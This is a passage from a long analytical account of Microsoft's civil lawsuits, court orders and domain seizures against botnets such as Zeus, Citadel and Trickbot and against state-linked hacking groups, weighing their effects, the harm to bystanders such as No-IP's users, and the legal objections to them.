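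Microsoft then had to run the service itself. For each lookup, its system either gave the correct address or sent the machine to a sinkhole. By Microsoft's count, over 16 days it blocked more than 609 million connections from some 7.65 million internet addresses and let through almost 35 million valid requests. If the two counts are comparable, about 5% of the traffic was legitimate. Hiller mentions no complaint of an outage.

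The parties settled before the end of the month. Peng got his domain back and in return agreed to work with Microsoft and China's national computer emergency team, to redirect every subdomain that either of them identified as part of the botnet, and to publish a zero-tolerance policy on illegal activity. No American judge could have obtained this cooperation by order, least of all from the Chinese emergency team, but the court's control over the domain gave Peng a strong reason to agree to it.

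Some security commentators expected the criminals to move to another dynamic DNS provider. The settlement bound only the defendants in the case, so it would not have stopped them.

### Researchers' sinkholes and the Citadel order

The secrecy that keeps a botnet's operators from escaping also leaves other defenders without warning. When Microsoft took over the Zeus domains in March 2012, it disrupted sites that security researchers were using to watch the botnet. The Dutch firm Fox-IT called the operation irresponsible. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes Fox-IT expert Michael Sandee, who said the takedown had hampered and even compromised large investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia. Sandee also accused Microsoft of publishing information that others had shared on a private mailing list, and predicted that people would share less in future.

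Microsoft's lawyer replied that an ex parte order required the company to involve as few people as possible. That explains why Microsoft didn't warn the whole research community, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the mailing list. The lawyer also defended disruption as a useful supplement to criminal cases that are hard to pursue.

Researchers made the same complaint in June 2013, when Microsoft acted against Citadel, a Zeus-derived malware that Microsoft blames for more than $500 million in thefts. Working alongside the FBI, the company disrupted over 1,400 botnets. According to the Swiss Security Blog, which Hiller cites, the seized names included domains that researchers already controlled. Infected machines keep contacting a domain after a researcher takes it over, so in a list of domains that the malware uses, a researcher's sinkhole can easily be mistaken for a criminal's server.

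*Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014), a commentary on the industry site CircleID, accepts that the Zeus and Citadel seizures upset researchers and perhaps foreign police, but argues that they did not harm the general public because only the botnets used the domains. The seizures could still harm the public indirectly, since researchers use sinkhole data to find infected machines and warn their owners.

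The Citadel order also granted a new power, which came close to letting Microsoft change infected computers rather than only receive their traffic. The court let Microsoft's server send the computers instructions that stopped the malware's harmful activity and unblocked the websites of antivirus companies. If a computer was still infected after two weeks, Microsoft could lock its browser on a warning page for 20 minutes. It could later repeat this every five hours for one day each week, until the owner removed the malware.

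The Swiss critic objected that sending such instructions changes a computer's settings without its owner's consent, which is illegal in most countries. Hiller considers this objection weak because Microsoft had a judge's permission. But an American judge's permission doesn't make the act legal in Germany or Japan. The court relied on Microsoft's Windows licence without explaining which terms applied, and a foreign court might read that licence differently.

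The US Department of Justice had been more careful two years earlier. Its order against the Coreflood botnet allowed a stop command to be sent only to computers "reasonably determined to be in the United States", and the FBI deleted the malware only with the owner's written consent.

### The No-IP outage

In June 2014 Microsoft used the Nitol method on No-IP, a much bigger dynamic DNS service run by the American company Vitalwerks. The targets were Bladabindi and Jenxcus, two malware families that let criminals control a victim's computer and steal passwords. Many of their control servers used No-IP subdomains. Microsoft reports over 7.4 million detections of the two families in a year.

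Microsoft asked the court for control of a group of No-IP's domains (22 according to Hiller, 23 according to Microsoft). The court granted the request ex parte, so No-IP had no chance to object. As with 3322.org, Microsoft had to take over each domain whole, sinkhole the malicious names and answer lookups for all the others.

This time the second half of the plan failed because Microsoft's system could not handle the innocent users' traffic, and their names stopped working. Hiller cites a figure of five million blocked users from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. That may overstate the number of people, since one customer can hold several names, but even a fraction of it would make this by far the most harmful of the suits for bystanders.

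Microsoft's published accounts are much briefer. Its list of cases describes the operation as a success and omits the outage. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023), in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, concede "a brief period of outage" for third parties but give no number. Amy Hogan-Burney had led the DCU, and Gabe Ramsey had represented Microsoft in the Zeus case. They considered the order and the technique sound, because the technique had worked in an earlier case, and only the implementation imperfect.

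They also defend the decision not to warn the provider, on the grounds that it "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action" with the criminals. The article offers no evidence for this, and the rest of the story makes the claim less plausible. On 9 July, within days of the takedown, Microsoft and Vitalwerks announced that they had settled and that the domains were back with their owner. Microsoft could probably have had the malicious subdomains switched off by asking No-IP, though someone there might have warned the criminals.

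The operation did hurt its targets. Hiller cites a trade-press report that it affected 25% of the groups behind "advanced persistent threats", which are long, well-organized intrusions, often by state hackers. Many of these groups evidently relied on the same cheap service as other customers.

Six days after the settlement, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on botnet takedowns (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Taking Down Botnets*, 2018). Boscovich (2014) testified for Microsoft that no person or organization could deal with these threats alone, and praised partnerships between companies and governments.

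### The objection to one-sided orders

In a 2021 article for Lawfare, a legal website, Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued that other courts should not copy these rulings. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey replied in their article.

Lubin and Marinotti object mainly to the use of temporary orders. Such an order should preserve the existing situation until a trial, but in these cases the takedown is the whole aim, and no trial follows. They say plaintiffs use "alleged (or manufactured)" urgency to get permission for an act that leaves nothing for a trial to decide. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that many ordinary lawsuits end without a trial, and that a default judgment is a proper ending if the defendants had a real opportunity to appear. They say Microsoft spends months looking for the defendants through subpoenas and requests abroad, and writes to them repeatedly, in their own language if it knows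 which one they speak.

This is a good answer for the operators. The people who attacked Microsoft's law firm in 2010 had notice of the Waledac case and chose not to defend it. But when no defendant appears, nobody with an interest in finding mistakes examines the company's evidence. Microsoft told the Waledac court that the domains had no legitimate purpose, and Paluck, who owned one of them, came forward only after it had gone offline.

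The two sides also disagree about whether judges understand the technology well enough. Lubin and Marinotti think judges cannot tell whether an order is narrow enough to avoid damaging networks or foreign relations. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey point out that federal judges decide patent cases about cancer drugs and artificial intelligence, and that they question Microsoft's witnesses at hearings. But in a patent case, the opponent brings experts too. No-IP's engineers could have told the judge how much traffic Microsoft's servers would have to carry, and would have noticed the kind of weakness that Microsoft's plan had, but they were left out because the hearing was ex parte.

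One remedy would be for the court to hear the intermediary in private before the order takes effect, unless solid evidence shows that it is working with the criminals. Verisign and the other registries already learn of an order before the operators do.

No judge oversees voluntary cooperation, which critics of takedowns often prefer, and it can also harm innocent parties. The Conficker coalition shut a few legitimate sites by mistake. People often cite the takedown of the Mariposa botnet by a working group of researchers as a better model than Microsoft's operations, but Dittrich writes in *Response to “How Microsoft Appointed Itself Sheriff of the Internet” (Part 2)* that it too harmed innocent third parties and that those involved have kept quiet about it. A lawsuit at least leaves a public record once the court unseals the papers, and Microsoft's critics have made good use of that record.

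Lubin and Marinotti would prefer an international system for such decisions. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey support the idea but object to leaving victims unprotected for the years it would take to build. The slow progress of the cybercrime treaties supports their concern about the delay.

They also say Microsoft learned from No-IP. Before filing suit, it now checks its plans with governments and other companies to avoid disrupting their work, asks trusted outsiders to verify the list of domains and the technical method, and contacts the owners of hacked websites that criminals are using. These precautions address the complaints from 2012 to 2014 fairly directly, but they are voluntary, and the only account of them comes from Microsoft's side.

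Compensation remains the weakest part of the procedure. Lubin and Marinotti call the bonds "absurdly low". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider $50,000 to $250,000 ample for infrastructure that only criminals use, and say the bond should reflect the cost to the party subject to the order. That reasoning fails if the infrastructure also serves the public, because a $250,000 bond shared among five million users would give each of them five cents.

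David Krone, then a law student at New York University, could not tell whether the No-IP settlement covered the losses of No-IP or its customers. He proposed a statute defining when intermediaries and users can claim damages after a takedown, and when the company that carried it out is liable.

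## Trickbot in 2020

Six years after the No-IP outage, Microsoft obtained another ex parte order, this time against Trickbot, a botnet that helped criminals lock the files of hospitals, companies and city governments. Like Rustock, the malware reached its main control servers by numerical address, so Microsoft needed the companies that hosted the servers to act. Some of those companies were in countries where an American order has no force.

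Microsoft's announcement of the operation, *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), puts the number of infected devices at over a million since late 2016. *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney, 2020) gives a range of one to three million.

### From bank logins to ransomware

Trickbot began as a tool for stealing bank logins. Its operators spread it through emails about topics in the news. Ducklin's *Microsoft on the counterattack! Trickbot malware network takes a hit* describes a June 2020 email that invited people to give their views on the Black Lives Matter movement anonymously. The attached document offered an Office update that was really the malware.

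When the owner of an infected computer visited a bank's website, Trickbot took over the browser. The login appeared to work as usual while the malware copied the password and sent it to the operators.

The operators could also add new functions to machines they had already infected, and they rented access to other criminals. Chesney, citing the security firm Intel 471, writes that customers needed a considerable record in the criminal underworld before the operators would even talk to them. North Korean agents apparently got access at least once.

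Some customers used this access to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. An infected computer regularly checked Trickbot's servers for instructions, which could include downloading another program. For many victims, that program was a type of ransomware called Ryuk. Before running Ryuk, the attackers explored the network by hand, looked for the backups and the most valuable servers, and timed the attack to do the most damage. Ryuk then encrypted the files and switched off the Windows function that could have restored them.

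This sequence gave defenders time to act, because a computer could carry Trickbot for some time before the ransomware arrived. If the computer lost contact with the control servers during that time, the attackers could no longer use those servers to send it ransomware.

Ryuk's victims, according to Microsoft, include the city of Durham in North Carolina, a US defence contractor and an IT provider for 110 nursing homes. On 27 September 2020 Universal Health Services, which runs over 400 hospitals and other facilities in the United States and Britain, shut down computers across its American sites to stop Ryuk from spreading. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reports that the attack disrupted all 250 of the chain's US facilities and that doctors and nurses went back to pencil and paper.

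### The election deadline

Before the US presidential election on 3 November 2020, officials feared that ransomware could lock voter registration records or knock out the websites that reported results. Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the operation, said that an attack on four or five precincts "would be a huge story" and a win for Russia, because Americans were already arguing about whether the results would be valid (Sanger and Perlroth, 2020, *Microsoft takes down a risk to the election*).

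There was little evidence of an actual plan to attack the election. According to Sanger and Perlroth, officials said nobody had yet directed Trickbot at voting infrastructure. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft had found the operators using surveillance tools to identify infected computers belonging to election officials. That would help someone prepare an attack, but it would also help a criminal charge more for access to those computers. Burt said Microsoft did not know whether Russian intelligence was involved.

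The deadline made Microsoft's task more modest than in some earlier cases. The company said from the start that it expected the operators to try to rebuild. To protect the election, it had to keep them busy for about four weeks.

### The order of 6 October

Microsoft filed its complaint in the Eastern District of Virginia on 6 October and got the order the same day, under the procedure it had used since Waledac. Its co-plaintiff was the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which, according to Microsoft (2020), connects nearly 7,000 financial institutions. Those institutions could easily show that Trickbot had injured them.

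Analysts examined about 61,000 samples of the malware and watched infected computers connect to its control servers, which gave Microsoft a list of the servers' exact IP addresses. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft and partners shut down major botnet* reports that Judge Anthony Trenga's order applied to nine data centres and other providers that hosted these servers. They had to disable the addresses, make everything stored on the servers inaccessible and suspend all services to the operators. They also had to block the operators from buying or renting more servers, which is difficult if the customer gives a false name.

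Ducklin points out that if an order like this covered a legitimate business's IP addresses, whoever gained control of them could take the business offline, read its email or replace the software it offered for download. Ducklin accepted this order because Microsoft had traced the servers to Trickbot. The order was also less likely than the No-IP order to hurt bystanders, since it named individual servers instead of domains that millions of people shared.

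Other companies supplied much of the evidence, as SC Media's *Microsoft and partners unite to target Trickbot infrastructure in legal takedown* describes. ESET, a Slovak security company, had collected tens of thousands of Trickbot's configuration files, which gave it a good view of the control servers. Symantec provided intelligence and supported the request to the court, as did Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network operator Lumen. The Japanese telecommunications group NTT also took part.

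### Servers outside the United States

Microsoft announced the operation on 12 October. Burt told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that all the American servers named in the order were offline by that evening. He said Microsoft had also made progress on the foreign servers, but did not explain how.

Microsoft's later *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that DCU staff in various countries contacted local internet providers directly, and that partners passed on the addresses of any further servers they discovered. For each new server, Microsoft identified the hosting company, chose a legal method and notified the host. It also went back to the Virginia court for further orders as the operators brought replacements online.

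Microsoft says it completed the whole process for some servers in under three hours, and that one provider acted less than six minutes after Microsoft contacted it. These are its best cases, and the update gives neither an average nor the countries involved. They suggest that a takedown can take only hours when the host is willing, whereas states typically take months to answer a formal request for evidence.

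Paul Vixie of Farsight Security, a company that analyses domain name data, told Bajak that the method would not scale because too many addresses were "behind uncooperative national borders". Bajak also reports that Trickbot had a decentralized fallback system that its operators could use if they lost their ordinary servers.

### The copyright claim

In a new claim that Microsoft hoped would help it abroad, the complaint accused Trickbot's developers of infringing the copyright in the Windows 8 software development kit, ready-made code that Microsoft supplies for writing Windows programs. *Thoughts on the Future Implications of Microsoft's Legal Approach*, a computer scientist's post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, explains that the developers had allegedly reused this code.

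Microsoft allows developers to use such code on certain conditions. A developer who copies it outside those conditions can be treated in law like someone who had no permission at all. If Trickbot contained the code, on Microsoft's argument a server that sent out Trickbot was also distributing infringing copies of Microsoft's software. Microsoft could therefore rely on copyright infringement as well as the harm to people whose computers Trickbot had infected.

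Microsoft expected the claim to work in more countries because copyright law is more common than computer crime law. Nearly every country belongs to the Berne Convention, a treaty that requires its members to protect works from other member countries. A hosting company in Brazil, for example, could ignore the order from Virginia, but Microsoft could ask a Brazilian court to enforce Brazilian copyright law. Many hosting companies also have a process for copyright complaints, though bulletproof hosts ignore those too. Microsoft's notices under its Statutory Automated Disruption program apply the same idea without a lawsuit.

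Some accounts of the case focused instead on Microsoft's trademark claim. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Uses Trademark Law to Disrupt Trickbot Botnet* (2020) quotes the complaint's argument that infected copies of Windows "still bear the Microsoft and Windows trademarks", so customers blame Microsoft for the criminals' actions. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* calls this a novel use of trademark law. But Microsoft had made trademark claims against botnets since Waledac, and Bentham's Gaze lists such claims among the usual grounds.

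Readers of Schneier on Security objected to both claims. One feared that courts would get used to stretching intellectual property law, and compared the risk to website blocking, which began with child abuse images and spread to commercial disputes. Another predicted that Microsoft would use such rulings to stop any program it disliked from running on Windows. A third replied that legitimate software tells the user what it will change, while malware hides its changes.

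This reply addresses the worry about trademarks better than the one about copyright, since a developer can violate a code license even if the program is completely open. A software company could in principle write a license that excludes a rival. The rival would presumably contest the claim in court, where a judge would hear both sides, but Trickbot's operators were never likely to do that.

For the same reason, the order only weakly supports the copyright theory. Bentham's Gaze calls it a precedent, but a reader of the post pointed out that the force of a precedent depends on the reasons in the judgment. A temporary ex parte order from one federal trial court does not bind any other court.

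Bentham's Gaze raises the more practical difficulty that malware authors can switch to another company's code, write their own, or disguise what they have copied, though this would take some work. The post also suggests that Apple, Google and other companies whose code turns up in malware could bring the same claim, so switching to another company's code might not help for long.

### The Cyber Command operation

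On 22 September, two weeks before Microsoft went to court, someone attacked Trickbot by sending infected computers a new configuration file. These files tell the computers where to find their control servers, but this one gave 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. Computers that accepted the file therefore looked to themselves for instructions and lost contact with the operators. The same thing happened on 1 October. Someone also added millions of invented victims to Trickbot's database, apparently to bury the real records.

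*Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet* (Nakashima, 2020) attributes the attacks to US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking arm, citing four unnamed US officials. Cyber Command declined to comment.

Neither attack disrupted the network for long. The operators showed signs of restoring it the day after the first attack. Alex Holden of Hold Security, a company that monitors Trickbot, told Nakashima that most activity resumed within two to three days. The second attack annoyed the operators, some of whom wrote to one another in capital letters.

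Cyber Command judges such operations by a different standard. Its doctrine of "persistent engagement" aims to wear opponents down by making them spend time and money on repairs. Chesney argues that this makes even a brief interruption worthwhile if Cyber Command can repeat it. He adds that operators who regained control of their machines might also restore the access Cyber Command had used to hijack those machines. The Trickbot operation, he writes, was apparently the first publicly confirmed case in which Cyber Command disrupted a non-state group outside an armed conflict.

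A company would have needed at least a judge's permission to do this, as Microsoft had when it sent comparable instructions to computers infected with Citadel. Axios' *Codebook* mentions concerns that the military might overstep its authority and intrude on people's privacy.

Microsoft and Cyber Command seem to have acted separately. Sanger and Perlroth write that Microsoft discovered Cyber Command's operation only after starting its own and that the two were apparently not coordinated. CyberScoop also calls them distinct efforts. The military attacks may have reduced the surprise that an ex parte order is meant to protect, because the operators had already had two weeks to repair their network and look for weaknesses. The attacks also make it harder to tell how much of the later disruption Microsoft caused.

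### Counting the servers

Microsoft claimed in its announcement that the operators could no longer start new infections or activate ransomware already on victims' machines. Other observers saw a slower and less complete effect. The figures below include counts by Feodo Tracker, a Swiss site that lists botnet control servers, and a test by Intel 471 described in iTnews' *Microsoft's anti-Trickbot ransomware disruption holding up*.

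| Date in October 2020 | Finding | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 12, early morning | Nearly two dozen control servers still responding | Feodo Tracker, in Security Boulevard |
| 12, 9:51 a.m. in New York | Six responding, all first seen in the previous 48 hours | Feodo Tracker, in Security Boulevard |
| 12 | No significant effect on Trickbot's operations | Intel 471, in Bajak |
| Following days | New infections in the hundreds a day, down from thousands | Hold Security, in CyberScoop |
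| 18 | 120 of 128 known servers disabled | Microsoft |
| 20 | None of the 16 servers listed in a new Trickbot sample responding | Intel 471, in iTnews |

By 18 October, Microsoft had disabled 120 of 128 Trickbot servers, which it rounds to 94%. It had identified 69 of them at the start and disabled 62. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, that the operators used as servers. These took longer because internet providers had to clean them without cutting off their owners. The operators then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft disabled all but one.

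The percentage covers only servers that Microsoft knew about, and the company warned against "misleading simplified snapshots". It is also a poor measure of how much control the operators still had, because a few working servers may be enough to send new instructions to many machines. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that Intel 471 still found a few working servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. Vixie was right about borders to that extent, although most of the replacement servers had gone offline within days. Duo's *Microsoft Continues Dismantling Trickbot* notes that the operators had looked outside the United States for those replacements.

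The best evidence that the operation was working came from Intel 471, which had taken no public part in it and had expected it to fail. By 20 October the firm said the disruption was global and had succeeded against Trickbot's infrastructure. Microsoft reported that the operators were spending their time rebuilding instead of launching new attacks, and had tried to use a competing criminal group to deliver their malware. The security company Cofense had already seen Emotet, another botnet, distributing Trickbot on 14 October.

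### Recovery and shutdown

The ransomware attacks continued. On 28 October the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the federal health department warned hospitals of an imminent threat. They named Trickbot and BazarLoader, a newer tool linked to the same group, as programs that often led to ransomware such as Ryuk. Trickbot's operators did not depend on one botnet, so the number of its servers was not a measure of the danger to their victims.

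Trickbot came back over the winter. In January 2021 police in several countries took down Emotet, and in February the security firm Check Point ranked Trickbot first in its monthly list of the most widespread malware. In November 2021 computers infected with Trickbot began to download a new version of Emotet, which helped to revive it.

The operators shut down Trickbot's servers in February 2022, 16 months after Microsoft obtained its court order. Intel 471 had seen no new campaigns since late December. Researchers generally attributed the shutdown to the malware's age, since security software could recognize it, and to the developers' move to newer tools and to the ransomware group Conti.

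### Did the operation succeed?

Before the results were in, Jean-Ian Boutin of ESET, one of Microsoft's partners, told Bajak that he was confident of "a very long-lasting effect". Trickbot returned within months, which suggests that he was too optimistic. Intel 471 had predicted "little medium- to long-term impact", and was largely right about the longer term. iTnews called that forecast too pessimistic when the servers stopped responding, but only eight days of results were available then, too few to test it.

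Brett Callow of the security firm Emsisoft made the forecast that holds up best, that even a temporary disruption could limit attacks during the election. Microsoft had much the same aim. Trickbot was weaker in the weeks before the election, and ransomware did not seriously disrupt the vote. But there is no public proof that anyone planned to use Trickbot against the election, so it isn't possible to say that Microsoft prevented an attack.

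The criminals also lost money and time because of the operation, and every computer cut off from them was safer for a while. Hospitals may have gained little from this, given the warning of 28 October. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many ransomware attacks the operation prevented, which would be a much better measure than the number of servers.

Several experts thought the operation would have limited effect without arrests. Symantec wrote that eradicating Trickbot would probably require action by governments in several jurisdictions. Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee told CyberScoop that the most successful takedowns combined technical action with arresting the operators. His firm cited Kelihos, which had not reappeared since Spanish police arrested its alleged operator in 2017.

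Authorities caught two of Trickbot's developers outside Russia. US authorities arrested Alla Witte, a Latvian, in Miami in February 2021, and South Korea extradited Vladimir Dunaev, a Russian, to the United States that October. Both pleaded guilty. Witte was sentenced to two years and eight months in prison, and Dunaev to five years and four months.

The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on seven alleged members of the group in February 2023 and on 11 more that September, when American prosecutors also unsealed charges against nine people over Trickbot and Conti. The US Treasury said that members of the group had ties to Russian intelligence services. In 2025 German police named Vitaly Kovalev, one of the first seven people sanctioned, as the group's leader. They believed he was in Russia, from where he could not be extradited.

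## Domain seizures against state-linked hacking groups

Trickbot's alleged leader is safe from extradition as long as he stays in Russia. Hackers who work for a government have even less to fear from foreign police, because the state that would have to arrest them employs them. Microsoft has nevertheless sued seven groups that it links to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, starting in 2016 with Strontium, a Russian group it now calls Forest Blizzard.

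Microsoft uses these suits to seize the hackers' domain names, since it has little hope of reaching the hackers themselves. Even a spy agency often buys domains under endings such as .com, which fall under the jurisdiction of American courts.

### The 2016 suit against Strontium

Strontium, also known as Fancy Bear, has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. American intelligence agencies accuse it of interfering in the 2016 presidential election. Its hackers rented servers in data centres around the world but often gave them domain names that resembled Microsoft's. The Next Web gives the examples livemicrosoft.net and rsshotmail.com. Such names made victims less suspicious but gave Microsoft a trademark claim.

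In August 2016 Microsoft sued two John Does in the federal court in Virginia that had heard the Waledac case. The company accused them of computer intrusion, trademark infringement and cybersquatting (registering a domain name to exploit someone else's brand). The court granted a temporary restraining order and, on 12 August, a preliminary injunction. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Microsoft Sues Fancy Bear* quotes the injunction.

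Microsoft had the domain names redirected to its own sinkhole and left the servers in place. *Why Lawyers Are Microsoft's Secret Weapon in Fighting Russian Hackers* (Korosec, 2017) explains that the lawsuit also helped Microsoft identify new targets of Russian spying. This may have been more useful than interrupting the spying, because victims of espionage often don't know that anyone is reading their files.

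Digital Trends quotes a court declaration by Jason Norton, a Microsoft threat intelligence manager, who could not rule out that the hackers would "use fallback mechanisms" to get around the order. He argued that redirecting the most important domains would still disrupt the group's current operations.

The hackers ignored the order and kept using new domains. Accounts differ on how many domains Microsoft took in the first year. TechTarget's *Fancy Bear C&C servers taken down by Microsoft lawsuit* says the court gave Microsoft 70 in August 2016. A July 2017 Daily Beast article, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Launches A Counterattack Against Russia's 'Fancy Bear' Hackers*, gives 70 as the total since that August. The second account fits better because the group kept registering new domains.

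### How the court monitor worked

In June 2017 Microsoft asked for a default judgment, a permanent injunction and a person who could approve later seizures. Without some standing arrangement, it would have had to return to the judge for each new batch of domains. Judge Gerald Bruce Lee granted the judgment and the injunction later that year, according to SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft*.

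The injunction permanently barred the hackers from breaking into computers belonging to Microsoft or its customers. SC Magazine says this may have been "a largely symbolic gesture", since Russia had shown little sign of stopping. The judge also ordered American registries, which could be expected to comply, to transfer to Microsoft any domain that Strontium used to attack customers or misuse Microsoft's brands. Foreign registries were only asked to cooperate, as in the Zeus case of 2012.

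Because the order covered any such domain, it also applied to names that Strontium had not yet registered. The court monitor, rather than the judge, decided whether a newly discovered domain belonged to the group.

In August 2018, Microsoft used this arrangement against six new domains it had found, including senate.group, adfs-senate.email and office365-onedrive.com. Three imitated the US Senate, and two others imitated the Hudson Institute and the International Republican Institute. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft Shuts Down 6 Russian Fake Websites* (2018) reports that the court-appointed monitor found "good cause" to believe that Strontium was "likely to continue". The monitor ordered the six domains redirected to a sinkhole. Microsoft did not have to file a new complaint or look for the defendants again.

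Domain seizures could be quick. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022), the company obtained a court order on 6 April 2022 to seize seven domains that Strontium was using against Ukrainian media and other institutions, and against government bodies and think tanks in the United States and the EU. By the next day, Microsoft had redirected the domains and informed the Ukrainian government.

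Microsoft published running totals, one of them in an August 2018 statement that SecureWorld quotes. No outsider has checked them.

| Date | Court-approved actions so far | Domains taken so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Not stated | 70 | Daily Beast, in Slashdot |
| August 2018 | 12 | 84 | Microsoft, in SecureWorld |
| Early April 2022 | 15 | More than 100 | Microsoft |
| 6 April 2022 | 16 | More than 107 | Sum of Microsoft's figures |

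Microsoft seized domains from Strontium 12 times in the first two years but only four times in the next three and a half. Strontium may have learned to avoid domain names that resembled Microsoft's, or Microsoft may have found fewer of those domains. The totals don't show why the seizures became less frequent or how much spying they prevented.

### Was it worth the trouble?

Many security experts doubted that seizures could keep up with the hackers' new domains. Terry Ray of the security company Imperva told SiliconANGLE (2018) that creating a domain is "far easier" than getting permission to take one. After the Ukrainian case, Infosecurity Magazine called the contest a "game of whack-a-mole". The court monitor reduced this imbalance but could not remove it, because Microsoft still had to find each domain and gather evidence, while the hackers only had to buy another.

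Jason Kichen of the security company Versive agreed that the seizures would not stop Strontium, but he expected them to make its work "markedly harder". He told TechTarget that secret infrastructure is difficult to obtain and use at scale. A group that has to replace it on somebody else's timetable loses some speed and quality. Slowing a group down seems a fair standard for judging action against espionage, since a few weeks' delay can protect a particular target even if the group never stops.

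The appointment of a monitor raised a different concern, about oversight. Richard Goldberg, a lawyer, told TechTarget that he thought Microsoft had used its lawsuits judiciously, but he asked whether judges who understood the technology would sufficiently oversee a permanent arrangement. He feared that orders might "essentially be rubber stamped". News reports said that Microsoft had offered to pay for the monitor. American courts often charge the parties for such appointments, but only Microsoft had come to court in this case, so a monitor who heard from nobody else for years would need to be unusually sceptical.

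Lamar Bailey of the security company Tripwire asked what rules would apply to the data that reached Microsoft's sinkhole. He asked whether Microsoft had to protect the data, would tell the victims, and could use the data for marketing. Microsoft says it notifies victims. Bailey's questions matter especially in espionage cases, because a list of the computers that Russian intelligence has infected is itself valuable intelligence.

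The monitor for Strontium served until March 2025, according to Microsoft's list of cases, which gives no reason for the end of the appointment.

### Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea

Microsoft used the same method against other governments' hackers. Its list omits domain counts for some groups. This section includes the Strontium and Star Blizzard cases for comparison.

| Group | Linked state | Date of action | Domains | Court monitor |
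|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium | Russia | August 2016 | More than 107 by April 2022 | Until March 2025 |
| Barium | China | October 2017 | Not stated | Until November 2018 |
| Phosphorus | Iran | March 2019 | Not stated | Still serving |
| Thallium | North Korea | December 2019 | 50 | Yes, no end date stated |
| Nickel | China | December 2021 | 42 | Until June 2025 |
| Bohrium | Iran | May 2022 | Not stated | Yes, no end date stated |
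| Star Blizzard | Russia | September 2024 | 66 | Not stated |

Phosphorus, which Microsoft now calls Mint Sandstorm, spied on activists, journalists, and people in business and government. It wrote emails tailored to each target and used fake websites to collect their passwords. Microsoft sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., and more than seven years later the court's monitor can still approve new domain seizures.

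Thallium impersonated Microsoft services to steal the passwords of government officials, human rights organizations and experts on nuclear proliferation. Microsoft (2019) announced that the Virginia court had given it 50 of the group's domains.

Nickel relied more on unpatched flaws, which let it install its own malware and stay in organizations' networks for a long time. Microsoft had tracked the group since 2016 and counted victims in 29 countries, including government agencies, universities and human rights organizations. According to IAPP's *Microsoft seizes 42 U.S.-based websites run by Chinese hacking group*, a Virginia court let Microsoft redirect the traffic of 42 sites based in the United States. The location of the sites mattered more than that of the victims, so cutting a connection that ran through an American domain could protect a foreign ministry on another continent. The order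 did not affect Nickel's infrastructure elsewhere, fix the flaws or remove malware already installed.

### Suing the hackers but not the state

Microsoft publicly ties each of these groups to a government but does not sue that government. Microsoft's *Complaint* (2019) in the Thallium case names two John Does and accuses them of running an "Internet-based cyber-theft operation". The Strontium papers describe the defendants as a "sophisticated and well-resourced organization" without naming anyone.

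Suing the people who control the domains instead of a foreign state makes the case much easier. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, and a plaintiff who sues one has to show that an exception applies. Microsoft avoids that dispute. It also does not have to prove who pays the hackers, only that the defendants attacked its customers or misused its brands. To bring the case in Virginia, Microsoft (2019) argued that the defendants had registered domains there and caused much of the harm there.

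Defendants in these suits usually do not respond. Court notices in the Strontium case told them that they must appear or the other side would "win automatically". SlashGear's *Microsoft Swats Russia's Fancy Bear With Ingenious Legal Takedown* notes that neither Microsoft nor the court could identify any individual, because the group paid for its domains with bitcoin or disposable credit cards. A hacker who appeared would have to reveal his identity to an American court, and a government that appeared for him would come close to admitting that he worked for it.

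The formal proceedings in such a case can be slow, and those against Thallium took more than 15 months from complaint to permanent injunction. Microsoft filed its sealed complaint on 18 December 2019, and the court made the papers public nine days later, together with the order for the 50 domains. A magistrate judge recommended a default judgment on 20 November 2020. Nobody objected, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021), filed on 5 April 2021, made the injunction permanent.

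NK News' *Microsoft won a lawsuit against North Korean hackers* (2021) points out that the court awarded no damages and calls the benefit unclear. Microsoft already had what it mainly wanted, but the judgment replaced its temporary order with a permanent one, which is useful against a group that keeps registering domains.

A default also means that no opponent contests the claim that a state is behind the attacks. The Virginia court ordered the two John Does in the Thallium case to stop, but it did not need to decide whether they worked for North Korea, so its ruling is not independent evidence that they did. Microsoft's attribution may well be right, and governments have reached similar conclusions about several of these groups.

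### Star Blizzard in 2024

Microsoft sued Star Blizzard together with a partner from outside the technology industry and timed the case to coincide with a criminal investigation. The group, also known as Coldriver or Callisto, has been active since at least 2017. In 2023 Britain and its allies attributed it to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

Star Blizzard studies its targets and then emails them, posing as someone they trust. A link in the email leads to a fake sign-in page, where the hackers collect the target's password. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024) reports that the group targeted 82 Microsoft customers from January 2023 on, about one a week. Its targets included over 30 civil society organizations. It was particularly interested in former intelligence officials, experts on Russia, Russian citizens living in the United States,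 and people who supported Ukraine.

The co-plaintiff was the NGO Information Sharing and Analysis Center (NGO-ISAC), through which non-profit groups share information about attacks. Access Now, a digital-rights group and member of NGO-ISAC, filed a statement in support. The statement included accounts from Russian victims, according to Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER*. The judge therefore had evidence from outside Microsoft, although all of it came from the plaintiffs' side.

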